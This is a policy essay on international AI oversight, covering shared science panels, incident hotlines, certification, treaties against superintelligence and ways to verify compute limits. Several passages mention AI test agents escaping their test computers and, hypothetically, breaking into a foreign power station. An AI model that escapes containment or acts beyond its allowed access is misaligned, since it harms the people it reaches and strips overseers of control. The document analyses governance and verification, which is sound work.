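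If Abiri is right, a country gains by keeping its safety rules whatever its rivals do. Unlike the developer that pays a fine when its competitor does not, the country would not be at a disadvantage, and it would not need to wait for a treaty. This supports strong national laws and weakens the claim that anyone who acts alone loses out.

### Which harms need other countries?

A country can deal with a harm alone if it controls either the place where the harm begins or the systems the harm would damage. The United States could take most of the steps needed to prevent another escape by test agents, because American companies ran most of the tests that went wrong in 2026. It could inspect those companies' test computers without China's help. Each country can also supervise its own banks, halt trading on its own exchanges and limit how much a bank lends on the advice of an untried model. But it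 needs the cooperation of other countries' regulators when the same bonds trade in several financial centres or many countries' banks depend on one foreign supplier.

Hacking calls for both national and international action. National law can give defenders a head start and make hospitals and water companies install patches. Keeping dangerous open-weight models off the internet altogether requires the agreement of every country able to produce them. Stopping AI from improving itself too fast requires the same kind of agreement once rivals are close enough behind the leading country to continue without it.

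Cooperation between countries matters most for armed forces. A government can keep humans in charge of its own nuclear decisions, but it cannot give its leaders more time to think if the other side's weapons keep getting faster.

Most countries have no frontier AI developer, so they need cooperation much earlier than the United States or China. Brazil can supervise its banks and repair the software in its power stations, but it cannot make a company in San Francisco or Beijing spend another month testing.

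## What could global oversight do, and what could it make worse?

Global oversight could help governments warn one another, keep unsafe models out of foreign markets or stop companies from building them. Stricter forms could prevent more harm, but they would also give someone the power to hold back useful technology. The table lists five possible functions, from the least strict to the strictest.

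| Function | Information that goes in | Who decides | What happens to a country that refuses | Harm it could reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared scientific assessment** | Published research | Scientists, with governments approving the summary | Nothing | All three (crashes, hacking, military crises) a little, by correcting mistaken beliefs |
| **Incident reports and hotlines** | News of accidents and attacks | Each government, for itself | Others may tell it less | All three, if the warning arrives in time |
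| **Common tests before release** | Access to unreleased models | National regulators, using shared tests | Other countries may distrust its models | Mainly hacking |
| **Certification for market access** | National AI laws and records of enforcement | An international body, whose members enforce its decisions | It loses trade | Hacking, and crashes if the standards cover finance |
| **Binding limits on development** | Training plans and the location of chips | A council of governments | Sanctions, and possibly force | Hacking by new models, and fear of a rival's superintelligence |

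### Shared science

The usual model for a shared assessment is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Hundreds of scientists summarise published studies, and governments approve the main summary line by line. The panel has no power over emissions. Its influence comes largely from the governments' approval, because a government cannot easily dispute findings its own officials have accepted.

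A similar panel for AI could tell finance ministries whether trading agents tend to herd, or tell generals whether AI could find hidden submarines. But it would depend on developers for many of the important facts about frontier models, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves. AI also changes much faster than the climate. The IPCC finished its sixth assessment in 2023, more than eight years after its fifth. Even a yearly report on AI might have come too late to warn banks about Mythos's hacking ability.

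### Incident reports and hotlines

A useful incident report covers what a system did, whom it harmed and who else uses it. Suppose a faulty update makes trading agents in Singapore sell bonds at 9 a.m. British regulators then have six or seven hours before the London market opens, enough time to find out which British firms use the same model. A report doesn't oblige anyone to act, so a country gives up little by sending one.

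A hotline could matter most when an accident looks like an attack. If AI agents escaped from an American company's tests and broke into a Chinese power station's computers, Chinese officials might suspect the US government. Over the hotline, the Americans could offer to shut the agents down and share their records. This would not prove that it was an accident, but China could wait a few hours to see whether the break-ins stopped.

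In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. The two countries would also tell each other in advance about major training runs and deployments, so that neither mistook a sudden burst of activity for preparations to attack. The researchers intend both measures as early steps towards a much stricter agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

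An international body can achieve a lot without legal powers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) can't fine a bank or overrule a central bank, but its members agree on recommendations and review one another's progress, and each country carries out the recommendations through its own laws. For example, the FSB publishes a yearly list of the world's most important banks, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital. It could do something similar for the AI suppliers that many banks depend on.

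This works in finance because the FSB's members already supervise their own banks and all fear the same crash. Most members have no frontier AI developer to supervise, and the two leading AI powers see each other as rivals. A body like the FSB would be much better suited to overseeing banks' use of AI than AI development in general.

### Common tests

If ten countries each demanded their own $20 million safety test, a developer would pay $200 million. A single shared test would cost $20 million, and it would give a model that is good at hacking one chance to escape from a test computer instead of ten. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, already has a similar system, in which testing bodies review one another's work and countries may not demand duplicate tests.

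In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes outside testing similar to aircraft certification. The government could block or reverse a release only because of four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The system would include safeguards against political favouritism. He also wants countries to coordinate their policies so that companies can meet compatible standards.

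Common tests would do little about herding, and they might not cover military AI. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems made exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and similar exemptions recur in the countries covered by *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). That study excludes defence, partly because governments often don't publish their military rules.

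### Certification and the threat of lost trade

A country's airlines can lose access to foreign airports if the country fails a safety audit. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, audits each country's system for supervising airlines and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground a plane, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from the United States if it decides that the country falls short of ICAO's standards. China and the European Union have related policies. Shipping works similarly, since ports can detain ships from countries that break the international rules.

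In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar system for AI. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or models. To get a certificate, a country would need adequate AI laws and a regulator able to enforce them. Other countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries at any point in the supply chain. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

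The proposal's cleverest feature is that a country could lose its own certificate by trading with an uncertified one. Sanctions often fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. Under this rule, sanctions would apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid them. But if a large market left the system, others might follow. Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most treaties had failed to achieve their aims and that those with enforcement tied to trade and finance were most likely to succeed.

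The comparison with aviation has three problems:

- **A plane has to land.** Officials can turn it away at the airport, but anyone with an internet connection can download an open-weight model from an uncertified country.
- **Aviation regulators know more about what makes a plane safe.** They have studied crashes for a century. AI testers have much less experience, and the models keep changing.
- **The biggest AI countries are hard to punish.** Banning a small country's airline costs American travellers very little. Banning American AI could leave European hospitals and banks without the models they use every day.

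The threat of lost trade would therefore work best on countries with little AI of their own. It could still be useful, because it would discourage companies from moving to places with looser rules.

The system could start small. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* suggests that a few major players could agree on minimum standards and let the trade rules attract others. Amodei would start with a coalition of democracies, which would share chips with one another, deny them to adversaries and gradually admit other countries that met their standards. Such a coalition would be easier to negotiate than a global agreement, but it would initially exclude China and so do little to calm the rivalry most likely to cause a war over AI. China might even see the coalition as an attempt to weaken it.

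### One model, from notice to refusal

Suppose a company in a certified country wants to build a model called Heron. Trager and colleagues suggest that countries could require a licence for any model whose training takes more than, for example, a trillion trillion (10²⁴) calculations. Training Heron will take a hundred times that many. Before training begins, the company tells its national regulator which data, methods and computers it will use. The company also needs its own licence, which depends on good security and a record of following the rules. The data centre needs a licence too, and would lose it if it rented computers to an unlicensed project.

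The regulator approves the plan and later checks that the company trained Heron on the computers it had named. Outside testers then find that Heron can break into a typical bank's network in three attempts out of ten, so the regulator refuses the company a license to release it. The company can add safeguards and apply again, or ask to release Heron only to people who defend computer networks.

Instead, it complains to a minister that a foreign rival is about to launch something similar. The minister overrules the regulator, and Heron goes on sale.

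The International AI Organization has not dealt with Heron so far. Its auditors now ask whether the country enforces its own law, decide that it doesn't and withdraw the country's certificate. Other members stop buying the country's AI products and stop selling it chips. Suppose Heron earns $3 billion a year, while the country's other companies sell $40 billion of AI products abroad. Those companies will press the minister to enforce the law.

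If Heron went on sale four months before the auditors finished, criminals have had that long to use it. If the company released it as an open-weight model, the minister's change of mind comes too late to withdraw it. The company might also have kept Heron for its own researchers, leaving other countries no obvious product to ban. The national licence could still cover Heron, but foreign auditors would find it harder to tell whether the regulator was doing its job.

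### OpenAI's proposal for a body that can slow development

Certification sets conditions for building and selling models, but it doesn't stop the frontier from advancing. In *Built for broad benefit*, a statement of OpenAI's plans published on 8 June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work could keep up.

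They did not say who would belong to the organisation, who would decide that a slowdown was needed or what would happen to a company that ignored it. A body that could only recommend a slowdown would resemble the FSB. One that could order a slowdown would need inspectors and penalties, which many governments that supported the general idea might oppose.

The same statement says that OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher, and believes AI may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. This plan is compatible with OpenAI's support for global oversight if, as Altman and Pachocki argue, people will need AI's help to make AI safe. But a company gives up nothing by supporting an organisation that doesn't yet exist. OpenAI's support would be more credible if it named a level of danger at which it would accept an order to stop.

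### A treaty against superintelligence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the closest existing model for binding limits. Its staff monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. If they find a violation, the agency can refer the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes a similar agency for AI. Its members would agree on limits on computing, turn them into national law and restrict sales of advanced hardware to countries that stayed out.

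The five permanent members all have nuclear weapons and share an interest in preventing other countries from getting them. The treaty behind the inspections lets the five keep their weapons, but a limit on frontier AI would fall most heavily on the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement it needs most. The nuclear treaty has also had failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons. The world has survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues fear that it would not survive even one superintelligence built too soon.

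Their draft agreement is therefore much stricter. It would ban any new training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would only require a licence. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit. People could keep using those models but could give them only limited extra training. Permitted runs above a hundredth of the limit would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. Countries would also ban research into more efficient training methods and faster AI chips, because either would let developers do more with the same amount of computing.

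The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, each with a veto. If the council found that a country had broken the agreement, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could use cyberattacks or military force to stop a project aimed at superintelligence. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. Other countries could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

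If the agreement worked, it would remove one possible motive for war, the fear that a rival will build superintelligence first. It would also delay models with new hacking abilities. It would do little about herding, and might make it worse, because banks would have fewer new models to choose from.

Using force could create the kind of crisis the agreement is meant to prevent. Members would promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation. But a nuclear-armed government that had just lost a data centre to an air strike might not keep that promise, especially if it believed the data centre was training a medical model.

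### The draft's own list of costs

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would have five main drawbacks. The world would lose some beneficial AI. Governments might misuse the new controls to become more authoritarian. The United States would give up its lead. Inspections might expose sensitive information. Industry and financial markets would suffer.

A sudden halt could cause the kind of market crash that oversight is supposed to prevent. Suppose investors value a company at $1 trillion, of which $600 billion depends on models it has not yet built. A treaty that banned those models could wipe out more than half of the company's value in a day. Its lenders and chip suppliers would suffer too. Governments could reduce the losses by introducing the limits gradually, and companies could continue to sell their existing models. But a long warning would give developers a reason to train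 as many large models as possible before the ban began.

Any kind of inspection risks exposing secrets. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. They propose letting national regulators deal with companies, so foreign officials would mostly see how well a country enforces its rules. Under the stricter agreement, foreign inspectors would examine the training code and data for every medium-sized run but could not take copies away.

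Scher and colleagues accept all these drawbacks because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million might reject the halt but still support a hotline.

### Who would control the overseers?

A body that can stop dangerous AI can also stop a rival's harmless AI, or ignore violations by its friends. The draft agreement would give the United States and China power over the other members, who would be bound by any amendments the two made by themselves. Each could also veto action against itself, so the council could not order a special inspection in China without China's consent, or condemn an American air strike without America's. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services and threats to restrain the other.

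The best reply to the objection that global oversight would concentrate power is that the alternative might concentrate it even more. Scher and colleagues argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a good answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but a much weaker reason to let two governments supervise ordinary medical or business software.

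Lighter forms of oversight can divide power among several bodies. Outside experts could test a model, a national regulator could decide whether to license it, and a court could hear the company's appeal. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood, gives environmental, social and economic groups equal votes in its assembly so that no one group can take it over. A similar board for AI would probably be fairer than a council of two, though slower. Trager and colleagues warn that powerful countries might not join a body in which they had too little influence.

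### Delayed medicines and defences

Delaying a useful model can lead to deaths. Suppose a new model would save 1,000 lives a month by speeding up medical research, so a three-month delay for extra testing would mean 3,000 more deaths. If the testing lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by one percentage point, it saves 10,000 lives on average and is worth the delay. If it lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, it saves 1,000 lives on average, which is too few to justify the delay.

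Oversight can reduce this loss by holding back only what is dangerous. A regulator could require a staged release that begins with hospitals and network defenders. The draft agreement would allow exceptions, even above the training limit, for medical technology, self-driving cars and other uses that its officials considered safe. But it would still stop developers from building better general-purpose models, possibly for decades, and nobody can predict which discoveries those models would have led to.

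Governments could also save time elsewhere. Amodei writes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval, and that AI might safely replace some of the slow experiments. If a government held a model back for three months but shortened drug approval by a year, patients would still get new medicines nine months sooner. This helps only if the government makes both changes.

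### Protection for those already ahead

Regulatory capture would be harder to correct in an international rule than in a national one. Trager and colleagues call industry capture of standards bodies an ever-present concern. Two of the twelve people who wrote their proposal worked at Microsoft at the time, though they did not write on its behalf. The proposal would apply licences only to very large models, which would spare most small companies.

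The stricter agreement would treat newcomers worse. Companies that had already trained models above the limit could keep selling them, but no newcomer could legally train a model as large. The existing developers would lose their future products but gain protection from most new competitors. Governments could respond by limiting the existing developers' prices or making them share their models with other companies.

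Poorer countries might also suffer if they could not afford a regulator good enough for certification. Under the certification proposal, the international body could inspect companies for these countries, which would cost less than setting up their own agencies. Sharing safe AI technology would also help, because countries that saw only the restrictions would have little reason to join.

### Rules that age quickly

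A limit on computing gets weaker every year because developers learn to do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model as capable as one that now needs 10²⁴ calculations to train would need only 10²² in a little over four years. Under the draft agreement, anyone could then train it without approval unless officials had lowered the thresholds.

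The draft tries to deal with this in two ways. The ban on research is meant to slow the improvement itself. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could also tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. Legislatures rarely act that fast. But rules that are easier to change are also easier to abuse, and companies can't plan around limits that may change overnight.

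Testing rules can go out of date too. Amodei warns, from experience with Anthropic's own safety policy, that a rigid list can waste 95% of a company's effort on requirements that turn out not to matter, and omit important dangers. He therefore favoured transparency laws in 2023 and 2024, and turned to compulsory tests only when the dangers became clearer. A treaty could specify the dangers to prevent and leave the tests to experts, who could revise them every few months. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho and colleagues similarly suggest that a slow international body might need to work with faster groups of experts.

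### An advantage for cheats

Strict limits on AI development hold back the countries that obey them and give an advantage to any country that secretly doesn't. Ho and colleagues expect fear of this to make some states especially reluctant to sign an agreement that sets such limits.

The advantage from cheating on a pause may be smaller than it sounds. Suppose two equally advanced countries agree to pause AI development for two years. One secretly continues, but to avoid discovery it uses only a tenth of the computing power it would have used openly. If progress is proportional to computing power, it gains in two years what it would have gained in about ten weeks of open development. The honest country might have fallen further behind than that in an open race.

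But a small team might find a much better training method without using many chips. If the cheating country's AI could also improve itself, a ten-week lead might grow quickly. The penalties would discourage cheating only if countries expected to get caught. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have required countries to report their own large groups of chips but left the rules for outside investigators to later negotiations. A country that distrusted its rival would probably want those rules settled before it stopped its own work.

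## Could anyone check that states and companies comply?

Governments could probably verify compliance with a limit on very large training runs after a few years of preparation, and they could check some simpler promises now. Rules on how companies use finished models internally, or how armies use them, are much harder to verify.

### From training to the battlefield

Training a frontier model is the easiest stage to detect, because it occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks and uses as much electricity as a town. Chips are easier to track than data or training methods, which anyone can copy without leaving a trace, because every chip has to be made, sold, powered and cooled. Few companies control this hardware, so a checking system would need the cooperation of only a small number of them, according to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific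 advisers.

A company can't hide a public release, but it can release a different model from the one it tested. If the model is open-weight, inspectors can compare the public file with the one the testers saw. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can change it at any time without telling anyone.

When a model is used only in-house, there are no customers who might notice a change. The same chips could answer customers' questions by day and help design the next model by night, and the building would look the same from outside. An army can do all this at a guarded site, and can also put models into drones. An inspector who examined a drone on Monday would not know what software it was running on Tuesday. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate the chances of verifying rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and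 "limited" after five years of serious work.

### A limit measured in calculations

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁵ calculations. Researchers count chips in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip that sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second during training. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would reach the limit in about 29 days.

If better methods cut the computation needed tenfold, an equally capable model would take 10²⁴ calculations, which 1,000 chips could do in the same 29 days. The treaty would allow this run, even though it was meant to stop models this capable. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite in their draft treaty against superintelligence, the tenfold cut would take about two years. Governments could lower the limit to 10²⁴, but they would then have to find much smaller sites.

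| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁴ | What the site looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 3 days | 7 hours | A huge building with its own power lines |
| **10,000** | 29 days | 3 days | A small building with unusually large cooling equipment |
| **1,000** | 9½ months | 29 days | A building with the same coolers as a hospital or supermarket |
| **100** | 8 years | 9½ months | A shipping container |

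The descriptions of the three smaller sites come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The paper cites a test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 chips, and missed all four that used less. Small sites are also hard to find in electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as a site with 100 chips.

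A higher limit on training calculations is easier to check but permits more dangerous models. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a limit of between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ calculations. Reaching 10²⁷ in 29 days would take a million chips, which would be very hard to hide.

A developer might also divide one training run among several small sites. This used to be impractical because the chips have to exchange so much data. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a Google DeepMind method that needed about a hundredth of the usual connection speed to train models with billions of parameters, with similar results. Ten buildings with 1,000 chips each could then do much of the work of one building with 10,000.

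### Records of chip sales

Sales records are most useful for new chips. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the chips, and three companies make the fast memory the chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production if they lost track.

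Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but located only 15% of the total in its survey of large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million would remain unaccounted for after further searching. If these were all in one place, they would need about a gigawatt of power, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, so they are more likely to be scattered among many owners.

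A sales record also doesn't show what happens after the first sale. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, most likely about 660,000. The US agency that enforces export controls has few resources to stop them. According to the think tank CNAS (2025), smugglers probably made more than twice the agency's annual enforcement budget in three reported cases.

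The buyer's name may not reveal the chips' purpose either. A Chinese trading firm called High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips by mid-2022, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The AI developer DeepSeek later grew out of that firm.

Without a reliable estimate of a country's total computing power, inspectors cannot tell whether it has declared all of it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including what it rents through the cloud, with a likely range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. If China declared 2.5 million, it might be hiding nothing or almost half of its total.

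Complete sales records would expose a chip maker's customers to foreign governments. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors could check samples instead.

### Visits to data centres

Inspectors can easily recognise a data centre from the inside and count its chips. Scher and colleagues propose that they also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that none has been converted into a secret data centre. But inspectors need to know where to look, and they cannot learn what the chips are calculating by counting them. A visit also exposes the site's equipment and security arrangements to inspectors who may work for a rival's intelligence service.

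Governments may hesitate to demand an inspection even when they have the right to. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can require an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, and the host may not refuse. No country has ever demanded one, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Permanent inspectors could check a site without one government first having to accuse another. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests doing the same at AI companies.

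### Monitoring the chips

Inspectors need the owner's cooperation, and probably new equipment, to find out what the chips are calculating. One option is a chip that securely records its own work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think this could eventually be the most precise method (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). But China would have little reason to trust a record kept by an American chip, and owners might have to replace many existing chips.

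Another option is to attach monitoring devices to the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a version that could work roughly like this:

1. A device on each cable turns all the data entering or leaving the data centre into short codes called hashes. Changing the data would change the code, and nobody can work out the data from the code.
2. The inspectors keep the codes and the company keeps the data.
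3. Later, the inspectors choose some codes and demand the matching data.
4. The company sends the data to a secure facility, which checks that it matches the codes and that the work was legal.
5. The inspectors learn the result without seeing the data.

A company could still train a banned model, but sending it out through a monitored cable would leave a code that the company might have to explain. The system would miss a model sent through an undeclared cable, or one that an employee carried out on a drive.

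Inspectors can detect violations without checking every record. Suppose a company produces 10,000 records a month, of which 50 come from a banned training run. If inspectors check 300 at random, they have about a 78% chance of picking at least one of the 50. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design like this, which doesn't require either side to trust the other's chips. The design relies on deterrence, so a cheat should give up when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, is greater than the expected gain.

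False alarms weaken this deterrent. If the checks wrongly flag one honest record in 1,000, an honest company will face at least one false alarm in about one month in four. One reader of the proposal objected that inspectors would learn to dismiss alarms, and that cheats could then go unnoticed. Repeating a check would resolve false alarms caused by random faults, but not those caused by a mistake that the checking software makes every time.

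Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that engineers have mostly agreed on a minimal version that owners could add to existing data centres. Harack and colleagues think a few years of intense work could make rules on data centres verifiable. Baker and colleagues warn that people will probably be able to get around the devices until researchers have solved a long list of problems.

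### Protected informants

Informants can reveal things that no satellite or cable monitor would detect, such as an order to skip a safety test. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar scheme for AI, perhaps with asylum for informants and their families.

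Informants are more likely to expose a large secret project than a small one. If each person on a project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, a team of 500 has about a 92% chance of being exposed that year, and a team of 20 has about a 10% chance. A government would choose loyal people and might threaten their families, so the real chances could be much lower. Informants can also lie, or reveal trade secrets that have nothing to do with any violation.

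A ban on AI research would depend heavily on information from researchers. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the new techniques used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nobody could reliably find every group of eight chips in the world. But perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview many of them. If AI systems take over most of the research, there will be fewer people to interview.

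Informants and interviews need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart expect low-tech methods like these to be critical if governments need verification soon (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025).

### How much could a country hide?

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, inspectors could find most sites with at least 10,000 chips if nobody tried to hide them. If a government did try, inspectors could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one near the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

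Plan A is a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a joint American and Chinese system of AI regulation. The group estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence, if it started a year before the deal. Readers discussing *Additional research for Plan A* cite a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, in a scenario where the world has about 200 million by 2029. The group says it is still very uncertain about these figures.

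With 1.5 million chips, a secret project could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ calculations in under five hours. Yet the forecasters think it would have less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, because the legal projects would have far more computing power. The secret project would take more than a decade to become decisive, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote some of the plan. So inspectors might fail to prevent some violations and still prevent one large enough to change the balance of power. One reader objected that China could benefit from cheating even if its secret project failed, since the deal would still slow the United States.

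Inspectors also have to work quickly. Scher and colleagues worked out how long different numbers of chips would take to reach their draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ calculations, assuming chips about two and a half times as fast as those in the earlier example. A group of 1,000 chips would need 12 days, so they want governments to register groups of that size by day 10. A group of 100 would need 117 days, so its deadline is day 100. But 100,000 chips would need less than three hours, so governments would have to supervise the largest sites from the start of the ban. These deadlines are targets, and finding deliberately hidden chips might take much longer.

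### Auditors between rivals

A company might show a private auditor things it would never show a foreign government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine AI companies in depth. The auditors would see how a company's models work, how it uses them in-house, how it divides its computing power and how it makes decisions about safety. The public would get a summary, and an auditor's conclusions would lapse if the company changed something important.

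Brundage and colleagues mainly want audits to reassure customers, investors, insurers and policymakers, but rival governments could use auditors too. Suppose the United States and China agreed that companies would test each new model's hacking ability before using it in-house. An American company could open its records to an auditing firm that both governments had approved, and the firm would tell Beijing only whether the company had done the tests. A Chinese company would do the same for Washington.

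But Beijing might suspect the American government of helping the company deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and say the top two are not yet feasible. The best current audits reach the first level, and auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest. An audit today might therefore satisfy an insurer but not a hostile government.

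Auditors might also want to please the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, make people wait before moving between auditing firms and AI companies, and set up a body to supervise auditors. If rival countries audited each other's companies, both governments would need a say in that body. American and Chinese auditors could work in mixed teams and watch one another, but an American company would then have to show its secrets to auditors chosen by the Chinese government.

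### Inspection without giving away secrets

Harack and colleagues call this conflict the central political challenge for some agreements, because a state that reveals enough to prove it is complying may feel less secure. Companies also face a serious risk, because a frontier model is a computer file that a thief could copy quickly.

Arms control offers a partial solution. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. Each team checked what left the plant without watching the work inside. Monitoring a data centre's cables applies the same idea to information. Harack and colleagues also suggest a shared data centre that both sides have checked, where a computer could examine secret data and report only whether the data showed a violation.

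Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from military sites, so that inspectors can get close to the data centres without seeing the military sites. This works only if armed forces don't run their most sensitive systems in those data centres.

Governments may instead demand an exemption for military AI, but a large exemption could make a limit on training useless. If a country with 2.8 million chips exempted 5% of them, those 140,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ calculations in about two days. Without an exemption, armies would have to let rivals check some of their most secret work. As a compromise, inspectors could count the exempt chips and make sure they were too few, or too poorly connected, for a large training run.

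### How much certainty is enough?

Nobody can guarantee that every country will obey every rule, as critics who call verification impossible point out. Some agreements are still useful with very little checking, but others are dangerous without a lot of it.

| Agreement | What governments need to check | What happens if they miss a violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident hotline** | Whether a warning fits what they can see themselves | They are about as badly informed as before |
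| **Shared tests before release** | That the company released the model it tested | One poorly tested model goes on sale |
| **Limit on training** | Where the large groups of chips are and what they are calculating | A rival may gain a lead |
| **Ban on AI research** | What thousands of researchers do with a few chips each | Better methods weaken any limit on training |
| **Limits on AI weapons** | The software inside the weapons | Their own forces may be at a disadvantage |

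A hotline can work between governments that distrust each other, because the one that receives a warning can wait to see whether events confirm it. The hotline would be useful without monitoring records, but they might help it further. Aarne and Petrie suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that secure records kept by chips could support a developer's account of an incident during training or testing.

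How reliably inspectors must detect violations of a limit on AI training depends on what a cheat could gain. Suppose a company would make $2 billion from a secret training run and lose $20 billion if inspectors caught it. A chance of detection above 10% should deter it. But a government that expects superintelligence to give it permanent control of the world might accept almost any penalty, particularly if it would be too powerful to punish by the time anyone found out. Inspectors would then have to find the project early enough for other countries to stop it, which is much harder than deterring a company.

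## What have governments agreed, and would rivals accept more?

Governments have agreed to study AI together, discuss its risks and warn one another of accidents, but no agreement limits what AI the United States or China may build. The two countries would probably accept more cooperation in areas where each would gain even if the other cheated. Inspections and limits on speed would be much harder to agree on.

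### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about limits on chip sales, and the two sides issued no joint statement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

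The table separates what both governments have since published from what only one of them has claimed.

| Meeting | Published by both governments | Published by China only | Said aloud by American officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lima, November 2024** | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| **Beijing, May 2026** | Nothing on AI | The leaders agreed to hold government talks on AI | Some "guardrails" are possible |
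| **Washington, September 2026** | An AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Nothing more | Trump is reluctant to add guardrails |
| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | No agreement on AI | Xi called for AI to stay under human control | The leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions |

The Lima statement covers only the final decision. It does not mention AI that detects a launch, picks out targets or advises a president. Neither side can check whether the other complies. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Sun Chenghao writes that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Sun suggests examining each step in the chain of decisions to find limits both countries could accept.

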